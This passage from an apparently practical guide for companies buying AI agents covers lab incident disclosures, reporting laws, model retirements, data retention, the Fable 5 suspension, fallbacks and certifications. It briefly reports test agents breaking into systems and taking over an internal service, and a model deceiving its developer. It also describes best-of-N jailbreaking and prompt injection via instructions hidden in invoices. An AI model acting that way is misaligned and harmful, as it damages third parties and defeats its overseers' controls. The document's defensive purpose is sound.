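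Both labs say their normal safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour. This is plausible, but a buyer should find out which of those safeguards its own agent has. OpenAI says the models in the incident lacked its cyber safeguards, its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and its automatic review of actions. A vendor that builds on OpenAI's model may have no equivalent of the automatic review, and should be able to explain what it uses instead.

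OpenAI's agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to spend on it. Business agents also get impossible tasks every day, such as matching a payment to an invoice that nobody sent. The buyer can limit the steps or minutes an agent spends on each case and have it pass unfinished cases to an employee. To check that the agent does this, the buyer can include a few unsolvable cases in the acceptance test.

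The evidence that newer models behave better is limited. Anthropic's most recent model stopped when it realised that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 did not. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three separate incidents that were not part of a controlled comparison. A buyer might treat them as a reason to consider a newer model, but would still need to test it.

Customers would often learn more from failures in ordinary use, and labs may not be the ones to report them. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees about Muse, an agent Meta has already deployed. Staff worried that Muse might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the posts described Muse reading Signal messages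 and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents.

The Muse mishaps involved no hacking, but an agent that confuses two customers' accounts could do serious damage at a bank or a clinic. A buyer who read only the labs' official disclosures would have missed these mishaps. Searching the news for the name of the agent as well as the lab takes a few minutes. If the search turns up a similar problem, the buyer can try to reproduce it with two invented customer accounts before giving the agent access to real ones.

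### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

An incident in October 2026, unrelated to model testing, affected customers more directly. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents took under 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, and that they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations, source code or model weights.

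The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports both positions. Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells Claude, so each has an interest in its own version, and an independent check would be especially useful.

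The summer incidents were more alarming, but this one calls for more immediate action from customers. A criminal who knows which employee manages a company's Claude account could send them a convincing fake bill or a message asking for the company's access keys. An affected customer should warn the employee and confirm any such request through a contact it already has. A company that gets Claude through a software vendor may have no account with Anthropic. In that case, the exposed details might be the vendor's, and the company would depend on the vendor to pass on the warning.

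An ordinary supplier review covers this kind of risk, with questions about who can log in to the lab's systems and how the lab checks its own suppliers. The intrusion alone is not a good reason to reject an agent that runs on Claude. If an investigation later finds that the intruders accessed conversations, a buyer that sends Claude confidential files should stop sending them until it knows whose conversations they were.

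### Who must report, and to whom

Several laws require labs to report incidents, but customers are rarely among the recipients.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must customers be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | No |
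| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act, for models that pose a systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | "Without undue delay" | The customer for whom the supplier processes personal data | Yes |

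The deadlines in California and New York apply to "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than the name suggests. In California, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An incident in which an agent overpaid 10,000 insurance claims would not qualify. The summer incidents caused no reported injuries, so only the deception provision could plausibly apply to them.

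Even when a lab must report an incident, California keeps the report confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without names, which may show buyers how common such incidents are but not which lab had them. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, so a customer that witnesses one doesn't have to wait for the lab to report it.

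The deadlines also start only when the lab learns of the incident. A report on an April incident that the lab discovered on July 24 would not have been late in California until August 8. A lab that monitors its models poorly can therefore meet every deadline, so a buyer should calculate the days from incident to detection for itself.

The EU's rules cover more kinds of incident. Under the Code of Practice, which Meta has not signed, a lab has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether these duties extend to models under test. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to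 open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, which may soon answer the question.

Customers are most likely to learn of an incident through the notices that data protection law requires. If a breach at OpenAI exposed personal data from a HubSpot customer's agent, OpenAI would have to tell HubSpot, and HubSpot would have to tell the customer. The customer would then normally have 72 hours to report the breach to its own regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Each step takes time, so the buyer should give the vendor a contact address that someone checks at weekends.

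This duty has gaps too. It applies only to personal data, so it would not cover a stolen product design or an agent that deletes stock records. A lab also usually holds its business customers' contact details for its own purposes, so after a breach like the one in October, the GDPR would require it to tell the people concerned only if the risk to them was high. For anything else, the buyer needs a notice clause in its contract.

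### Using public incident databases

Buyers can quickly find incidents that a vendor hasn't mentioned by searching public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI and lets anyone submit one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. A buyer should search both databases for the names of the lab, model, vendor and agent, because an incident may appear under only one of them.

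The entries are pointers to evidence, and a buyer should follow their links to the original reports before putting anything in its file. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, named after the model in Meta's test, says only that the model "reportedly" exploited a flaw. It dates the incident August 5, the day Meta confirmed it. A buyer who took that as the date of the break-in would conclude that Meta detected and disclosed it the same day. An AI system wrote the summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

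The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of safety. A model that millions of people use will generate more reports than an obscure one, even if it fails less often. Databases that rely on the press also miss whatever companies keep to themselves, which probably includes most wrong refunds and overwritten records. Repeated faults are more useful to look for, especially if the second report came after the company said it had fixed the problem.

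### Why candour can look like failure

Anthropic found its incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If it had checked a random sample of 1,000 runs instead, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. With 10,000 runs, the chance would have been about 36%. In either case, Anthropic could probably have truthfully said that it had looked and found nothing, and its record would look cleaner today.

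A buyer who only counts disclosed incidents will tend to favour labs that search less. It is better to ask a lab with no disclosures how many runs it has reviewed, from what period, and what it was looking for. Anthropic publicly encouraged other labs to do reviews like its own, so these questions should not surprise them. If a lab has done no such review, its clean record gives the buyer very little information about its models.

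Labs also face legal risks when they disclose incidents. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court has yet to rule on these allegations, but OpenAI's own report, which lists missed warnings, could help anyone trying to prove that the company should have acted sooner. Lawyers at other labs may decide it is safer to publish less.

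The state still has good reason to sue if it believes the safeguards were inadequate, because a company shouldn't escape responsibility by confessing. The case could also help buyers, since OpenAI may have to produce internal documents it would never have published, and a judgment or settlement might require specific changes to its testing. A buyer with a large OpenAI contract should check on the case before each renewal.

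A buyer should judge the event and the disclosure separately, because candour does not make up for a bad record. OpenAI deserves credit for describing the warnings of May and June, but it still restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Repeated failures with the same cause count against a lab however openly it describes them. A single failure counts for much less if the lab found it, told the victims within days and explained what it changed.

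For most buyers, a dated and independently checked account of a lab's failures matters mainly as a tiebreaker between otherwise equal agents, as good governance does. An insurer that has already chosen an agent from a lab that discloses nothing doesn't need to cancel the contract. It should assume that it will have to find problems without the lab's help, and use the time it would have spent reading disclosures to check more of the agent's payments.

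## Checking how a lab releases, changes and withdraws models

In daily operations, a lab's release practice may matter more than its safety framework, because an agent's behaviour, data terms and availability can all change with the model. A company that adopted Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026 had to let its data be stored for 30 days, and three days later it lost all access to the model, even though nothing had gone wrong with its own agent.

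### What version pinning fixes

Software can request a model by a dated version or by a general name. A request for "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" goes to the version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI dated April 14, 2025. A request for "chatgpt-4o-latest" went to whichever version OpenAI had assigned to that name at the time. Version pinning means fixing a deployment to one dated version so that its behaviour does not change without notice.

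When a lab retires a pinned version of a model, requests to it return an error and somebody notices. Private DevOps warns that using the general name instead replaces this visible error with a change that can go unnoticed. The agent carries on with a different model, and nobody may notice that it has begun to read the refund rules differently. The visible error is usually better for an agent that can spend money. An agent that tells staff how much holiday they have left can probably use the general name.

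Pinning a model version does not prevent changes to the software around it. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it had added a filter that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, as the company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who requested the model by the same name therefore got different results.

Buyers of finished agents often can't pin a model version because the vendor chooses the model, as HubSpot did when it moved its customers' agents to GPT-5. The buyer can ask whether the vendor pins a version and how it tells customers about a move, and can also watch for changes itself. The insurer that checks 50 random claims a week to limit its losses can use the same checks to detect a change. Suppose its agent normally makes errors on 2% of claims and a change raises the rate to 10%. If the insurer investigates whenever it finds four or more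 errors, it has about a 75% chance of catching the change in the first week. When nothing has changed, it will investigate in fewer than one week in 50.

### How much notice the labs give

The policies below apply to models that companies reach through a lab's API, the connection that lets other software use a model.

| Lab | Ordinary models | Preview and specialised models | Notice given in 2026 |
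|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months (about 180 days) | 3 months (about 90 days) for specialised models; previews may get only 14 days | GPT-5: 183 days; GPT-4.1: 92 days |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | No published retirement date for Mythos 5 | Fable 5: none, because of a government order |
| Google | Dates set model by model, some of them only as "earliest" dates | Preview models listed separately, in the release notes | Imagen 4, an image model: 63 days |

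OpenAI has the longest minimum notice period, but it makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. In August, it promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases on its *Deprecations* page, but it had removed that sentence by November. OpenAI has also given less notice than its policy requires. On October 14, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, and gave no reason on the page. That was three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models.

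endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software loses support, lists Anthropic's 60-day minimum. Anthropic also publishes dates before which it won't retire its current models, and some of them run to September 2027. A buyer may find such a date more useful than the minimum. Google's dates work in a similar way. Google's *Gemini deprecations* page gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an "earliest" shutdown one year after its release, while Google Cloud had announced no retirement date at all for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 63 days for Imagen 4 come from a copy of Google's change log at Tech Dev Notes (2026).

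A buyer that gets the model through a vendor may have less than the full 60 days to prepare. The vendor may spend the first 30 days testing the replacement and adjusting its instructions, which would leave the company with the refund agent 30 days to repeat its acceptance test, rerun its simulated attacks and watch the new model on live complaints.

The recommended replacement can also change during that time. In August, OpenAI recommended that GPT-5 customers move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, so a company that had started early had tested a model OpenAI no longer recommended. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in its API on December 11. If HubSpot still uses GPT-5 directly through OpenAI, it will have to move its customers' agents for the second time this year.

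The notice period depends on where the buyer gets the model. In January, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from the product, but it made no change to the API. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, sets retirement 18 months after a model's launch but can shorten the notice if it finds a security problem. ServiceNow gets GPT-5.2 through Azure, so Microsoft's dates are the relevant ones for its customers. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* cover only the platforms that Anthropic operates.

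Labs also withdraw tools built around their models. On June 3, OpenAI gave 180 days' notice that it would close Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents. Companies that have trained their own variants of an OpenAI model also lose them when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model.

Google may be moving towards a different approach. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, it announced automatic routing for its Gemini 2.5 models on December 1, so that existing software may continue to work. Requests for an old model will presumably go to a newer one. This would spare customers a sudden failure, but they might not notice that the model had changed. Anyone who relies on those models should find out whether they can switch the routing off.

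A buyer with its own API account can automate much of this. OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the model list available through its API, so a short program can check them every morning. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by access key and model, then search it for models that are about to be retired. The agent most likely to break when a model is retired is one that a former employee set up and nobody else remembers.

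GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months from its dated release to its shutdown, and GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21. A buyer signing a three-year contract should budget for one or two forced model changes, with a full retest each time.

### Staged access and weaker substitutes

Labs now release some models to a few customers first. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved partners. OpenAI offers security work in two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to "approved defenders", according to its *Changelog*. Most office agents don't need such models, but a buyer should ask whether the vendor demonstrated its agent on a model the buyer will get.

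Preview features are a more common problem. In June, Google released a public preview of a tool that lets Gemini 3.5 Flash operate a browser or a phone. OpenAI advises against using preview models for critical business work unless the customer can move at short notice. If an agent that pays claims depends on a preview, the insurer should wait for the full release or have employees approve the payments.

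Even a customer with full access may not always get the model it chose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to also catch some harmless requests, and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

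That average may not apply to a particular buyer. A shop's refund agent might never trigger a classifier, while a drug company's agent could trigger one throughout the day, because at launch Anthropic diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. If the insurer's agent matched the average and each claim were one session, Opus 4.8 would handle part of up to 15 of its 300 daily claims. Anthropic notifies the user each time, but an agent that works overnight has no user watching, so the vendor's software has to record the notice. The buyer should ask to see one in the logs.

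Opus 4.8, the substitute for Fable 5, is a capable model, and a weaker answer is often better than a refusal. But an acceptance test on Fable 5 doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 follows the same instructions, so the buyer should have the vendor run part of the test on Opus 4.8 too. This matters particularly for hidden instructions, because an attacker might put a paragraph about hacking in an invoice just to move the agent onto the weaker model.

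### The dispute over Fable 5's data

Anthropic also introduced a rule that it would store Fable 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days, whether customers bought the model directly or through a cloud company. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode existing agreements on zero data retention. Those agreements still covered older Claude models, but customers could not use Fable 5 under them.

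Anthropic's reason was that some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, a technique Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* calls best-of-N jailbreaking. An espionage campaign may be spread over many accounts. A system that examines each request and then discards it would miss both. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data. By default, its staff could not read the conversations, but a small group of reviewers could open flagged ones, and a log they could not alter would record each access.

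This argument is sound, and OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days unless it has approved a customer for stricter terms. But the companies that had negotiated zero retention were often the least free to give it up. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says these companies told it that adding another company that stores sensitive data meant notifying all their own customers and changing contracts. Some also worked under rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and those rules did not allow a reviewer at Anthropic to read them. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which resells Fable 5, told its own employees the day after the launch not to use it for work.

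OpenAI was the first to offer an alternative to Anthropic's data-logging rule. On August 19, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and uses that to decide whether to act against the account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed that outsiders could not at that point check that the system could find patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

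Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, after working on it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

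*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the announcement as a retreat after pushback from customers. The retreat was only partial, because The Stack notes that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. If a law firm has promised its clients that nobody keeps a copy of their documents, it would still break that promise by keeping the copy in its own cloud account.

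The rollout was also incomplete in late November. The November 24 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still listed 30 days as the default retention period for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on every cloud, and described the new safeguards as due in phases from the fall. In the meantime, eligible customers could have zero retention for their own internal applications, an arrangement Anthropic calls temporary and can withdraw. Zero retention may also extend to business customers of some products built on Claude, so a buyer who gets Claude through a vendor should ask whether the vendor's product is included.

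OpenAI's promise has conditions too. Under its documentation from the same week, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if it gives written notice in advance. It would then hold the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff may read content that its systems have flagged if they need to investigate a severe risk. Zero retention also doesn't cover many features. For example, OpenAI keeps uploaded files, stored conversations and agent service records until the customer deletes them. A vendor that promises zero retention "wherever possible", as HubSpot does, may be thinking of exclusions like these.

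A buyer with sensitive data should ask which features its agent uses and whether zero retention covers each one for the exact model in service. It should ask again whenever the model changes. Companies that buy directly from Anthropic can also separate their work by workspace, because the lab applies retention to each one. For example, an insurer could process medical claims in one workspace, on an older model with zero retention, and use Fable 5.2 for marketing in another.

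### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic received an order from the US government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the programmer Simon Willison recorded one last successful request before the errors began. Vercel, which passes requests to many labs' models, also cut off its customers.

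The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product. Customers did not need to decide whether Anthropic was right, because their agents had stopped working either way.

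| Date | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5: everyone; Mythos 5: approved partners |
| June 12 | Nobody |
| June 26 | Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |
| July 1 | Fable 5: everyone who used Anthropic's own platforms |
| Soon after July 1 | Fable 5: customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds |

Customers went without Fable 5 for 18 full days, and those who bought it through a cloud company waited longer. They could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, which Fortune (2026) confirmed were unaffected. DW, citing a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the authorities. Anthropic also trained the stricter classifier that now diverts a larger number of harmless coding requests.

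The damage was probably limited, because few companies would have moved important work to a three-day-old model. The same order six months later would have been much more disruptive. This is a good reason to wait a few weeks before moving an agent to a new model, and to keep the old one available in the meantime.

Buyers outside the United States face a greater risk of losing access to a model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept serving only US citizens, which would have cut off nearly all of a German insurer's staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Few buyers will want to restrict access this way, and they could avoid doing so by having a fallback model that any employee may use.

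The government restricted OpenAI in a milder way. On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, each of which the government had approved (Stan, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI complied with the government's request but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department cleared the model after further tests, and the public release began on July 9 (Quartz, 2026).

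For OpenAI's customers, this meant a 13-day delay, but agents already running on GPT-5.5 were unaffected. A delay does little harm unless the buyer has planned around the new model, such as by promising its own customers a feature that needs it. Losing a model already in use is worse. devtake believes the Fable 5 order was the first of its kind for a leading US lab.

### Ordinary outages

Technical failures are a more familiar risk. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded its systems, and ChatGPT and the API worked badly or not at all for more than four hours. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, so a buyer that had planned to switch from one to the other during an outage would have gained little.

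Labs publish a history of outages on their status pages. A buyer can add up the hours of downtime over the past six months, counting only the service its agent uses, because a lab's chat product may fail while its API keeps working. Buyers should also convert availability percentages into hours. A service that is available 99.5% of the time can be down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, which hardly matters for a weekly report but could leave a support desk with several hundred angry customers.

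### Testing a fallback

Vendors often say that they can switch to another model if necessary. Whether this helps depends on what has failed.

| What fails | An older model from the same lab | A model from another lab | Employees doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab withdraws one model | Helps | Helps | Helps, slowly |
| The lab has an outage | Doesn't help | Helps, unless both labs rely on the same cloud or network company | Helps, slowly |
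| The vendor's own software fails | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps, slowly |

An older model from the same lab is the easiest substitute and would have been enough in June. It usually needs fewer changes to the agent's instructions, and the buyer may already have test results for it. A model from a second lab gives wider protection but comes with different data terms, which the buyer should settle before an emergency. In either case, the buyer should check that the lab isn't about to retire the fallback model.

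The company with the refund agent can test a fallback with little extra work by repeating its acceptance test on the second model. The test should include the simulated attacks, because the second model may read complaints as well as the first but be easier to mislead. The company should also ask the vendor to make the switch once during a quiet hour and time it, since a vendor that refuses or needs two weeks to prepare doesn't have a working fallback.

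Suppose that adjusting the instructions, running the tests and watching the first live cases takes 80 hours of staff time, which costs $3,200 at $40 an hour. Without a fallback, an 18-day suspension would leave the company with about 12,000 complaints to answer by hand. At four minutes each, that would take 800 hours and cost $32,000, if the company could find enough staff. The test would therefore pay for itself if the chance of such an interruption during the agent's life were more than one in ten. The possibility of shorter outages slightly strengthens the case for testing, but a company with only 200 complaints a month should probably answer them by hand.

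The company also needs people who remember how to do that. If it dismisses its whole refunds team after the agent's first good year, it loses the only fallback that works in every row of the table. Keeping a few employees on the difficult cases preserves the skill.

### When a request fails halfway through a task

An agent failure is a nuisance before a task starts, but can cost money once the task is under way. The insurer's agent might read a claim for a fire at a chemical warehouse, check the policy, send the payment and then ask the model to write up the case. If a classifier blocks that last request, the insurer has made a payment with no record of the reason. If the vendor's software then restarts the task from the beginning, the agent may pay the claim again.

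The buyer can have the vendor simulate a refusal after each step of a task, using a payment system that moves no money. The agent should record the steps completed, mark the case as unfinished and pass it to an employee. It should not keep rewording the request until the classifier lets it through. The lab might also see that as an attack, which could put the vendor's account at risk. The testers should repeat the exercise with a lost connection and with the error a retired model returns, because the vendor's software may handle each differently.

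The safest protection against double payment is a control outside the agent. If the insurer gives every claim its own payment reference and sets its payment system to reject repeated references, a restarted task can't cause a second payment. Any agent that can order goods or issue refunds needs a similar control, whichever model it runs on.

The agent's log should show which model handled each step. Otherwise, an employee investigating a wrong payment can't tell whether the mistake came from the chosen model, a weaker substitute, or a model change the vendor made the night before. If the vendor can't supply this information, the buyer should not let the agent handle payments that the buyer couldn't recover.

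## Using outside ratings, certificates and assessments

A vendor that can't say which model handled a payment may still hold a certificate or cite its lab's first place in a safety ranking. Buyers can review such evidence much faster than they can run an acceptance test, but very little of it covers the agent itself. Most of it concerns the lab's policies or the vendor's data security. The value of a rating or certificate depends on what the assessors examined, how much the company let them see and who paid them.

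### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed recent rating of labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
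| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall score (an A is 4.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports, and sent all nine companies a survey, which five answered. They had no access to the labs' internal systems. The institute says it can't verify what companies say and has to assume official reports are truthful. A low grade may therefore mean that a company does little about safety or that it publishes little.

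The evidence is also old. The institute stopped collecting it on June 3, before Anthropic released Fable 5 and before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed the summer's break-ins. The index comes out twice a year, so a buyer reading this edition in 2027 should look for a newer one.

The institute has its own policy positions. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A lab can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the organisation that publishes the ranking.

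Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, counts for a sixth of the total. Leaving it out does not change the order of the top three when their letter grades are averaged. With existential safety, the averages are 2.55 for Anthropic, 2.10 for OpenAI and 1.95 for Google DeepMind. Without it, they are 2.80, 2.26 and 2.14. These averages are approximate because the letter grades leave out the decimals in the official scores.

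The other five domains also contain little about office work, which is a more serious problem for buyers. None of the indicators is specifically about prompt injection or mistakes in business tasks. The "current harms" grade combines user privacy and safety benchmarks with watermarking and military contracts, so an insurer can't tell from a B- how the lab did on privacy alone.

Information sharing and governance are probably the most useful domains, because they cover incident reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns. The evidence behind the grades is even more useful. For example, the institute surveys labs about their financial ties to outside testers and publishes the answers in full.

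Differences of a few tenths deserve little weight. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. Larger gaps can still mislead. Mistral came last with 0.33, and the institute advises it to publish a full safety framework. That matters more to a company that relies on Mistral to host its model and warn it of flaws than to one that runs a downloaded Mistral model on its own machines and has tested it thoroughly.

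### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers led from Stanford University publish a narrower index that measures how much companies disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 in the previous edition in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

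Many of the points are unrelated to an agent's reliability. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the score sheets behind the index, includes an indicator for whether the company names the program that collects web pages for training and explains how websites can opt out. OpenAI's entry names GPTBot and gives the instructions. This information is useful to publishers but doesn't help an insurer decide whether the model can read an invoice.

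A high score also doesn't mean the facts a company disclosed are reassuring. The score sheets are most useful as a directory, since they quote the documents in which each lab describes its practices. All the sheets predate the models that labs released in 2026.

### What SOC 2 and the ISO certificates cover

Buyers will see certificates more often than ratings, because many vendors need certificates to sell to large companies. The vendor normally chooses and pays the examiner, as companies do for financial audits. The result can still be useful, but the buyer should check who the examiner was.

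In a **SOC 2** examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over a system that the company has described. The examination must cover security, and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For instance, the auditor might pick 25 former employees and check whether the company closed their accounts on time.

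The buyer should ask for the full Type 2 report, which vendors usually share under a confidentiality agreement, and check that the system description includes the agent and that the audit period covers it. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work in July 2026, so a report on the twelve months to June could not have covered the launched product. The auditor may also have "carved out" suppliers such as the lab or the cloud host, which means that it tested only the vendor's own controls. The report also lists the tests that failed and the controls that the vendor expects customers to operate.

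For **ISO 27001**, a certification body checks that a company has a working system for identifying information security risks, choosing controls, reviewing them and correcting failures. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. Customers usually see a single page, so they learn much less than from a SOC 2 report. They should read the certificate's scope, because a certificate for one office or product doesn't cover another, and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company chose.

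The **ISO/IEC 42001** standard, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people, and monitor them in use. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. In 2026, Anthropic still took about three months to notice the earliest of its models' break-ins. A company can have a proper process for finding problems and still find one late, so the certificate wasn't necessarily wrong.

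None of these documents shows that an agent behaves safely. Suppose the insurer's claims agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice and pays $2,000 to a criminal. The vendor may have encrypted the data, restricted every login, listed prompt injection in its risk register and put a manager in charge of that risk, so it could still pass all three examinations. Processing integrity comes closest to covering this failure, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but vendors often leave it out. Even when they include it, an auditor who confirms that the payment system sent the amount the agent requested hasn't checked whether the agent should have requested it.

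### Certificates for agents

Some newer certificates do cover agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It combines a review of the certified company's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent, including attempts to mislead it. This is much more relevant to a buyer than a certificate for a management system.

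The tests have to cover the same agent the buyer will use. A vendor might earn the certificate with a support agent that can only answer questions, then sell the buyer a version that issues refunds. The buyer should ask for the test report and check which model version was tested, which tools it had, how many attacks the testers tried and what failures they found. The buyer should also consider the certifier's incentives. A certifier that also insures agents has reason to want accurate tests, because bad ones would cost it money in claims, but it also earns more if more companies qualify.

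Certifiers have failed in ways that buyers of agents could encounter again. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked the sites every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from TÜV Rheinland. The certifier had inspected PIP's quality system on visits it announced in advance, but it hadn't tested the implants.

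Buyers can catch the simplest problems with a few minutes of checking. A certification body should be accredited for the particular standard by a national authority, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. A SOC 2 auditor must be a licensed accounting firm. If a certificate doesn't appear in the issuer's register, buyers should contact the issuer before relying on the certificate.

### What assessors can see inside a lab

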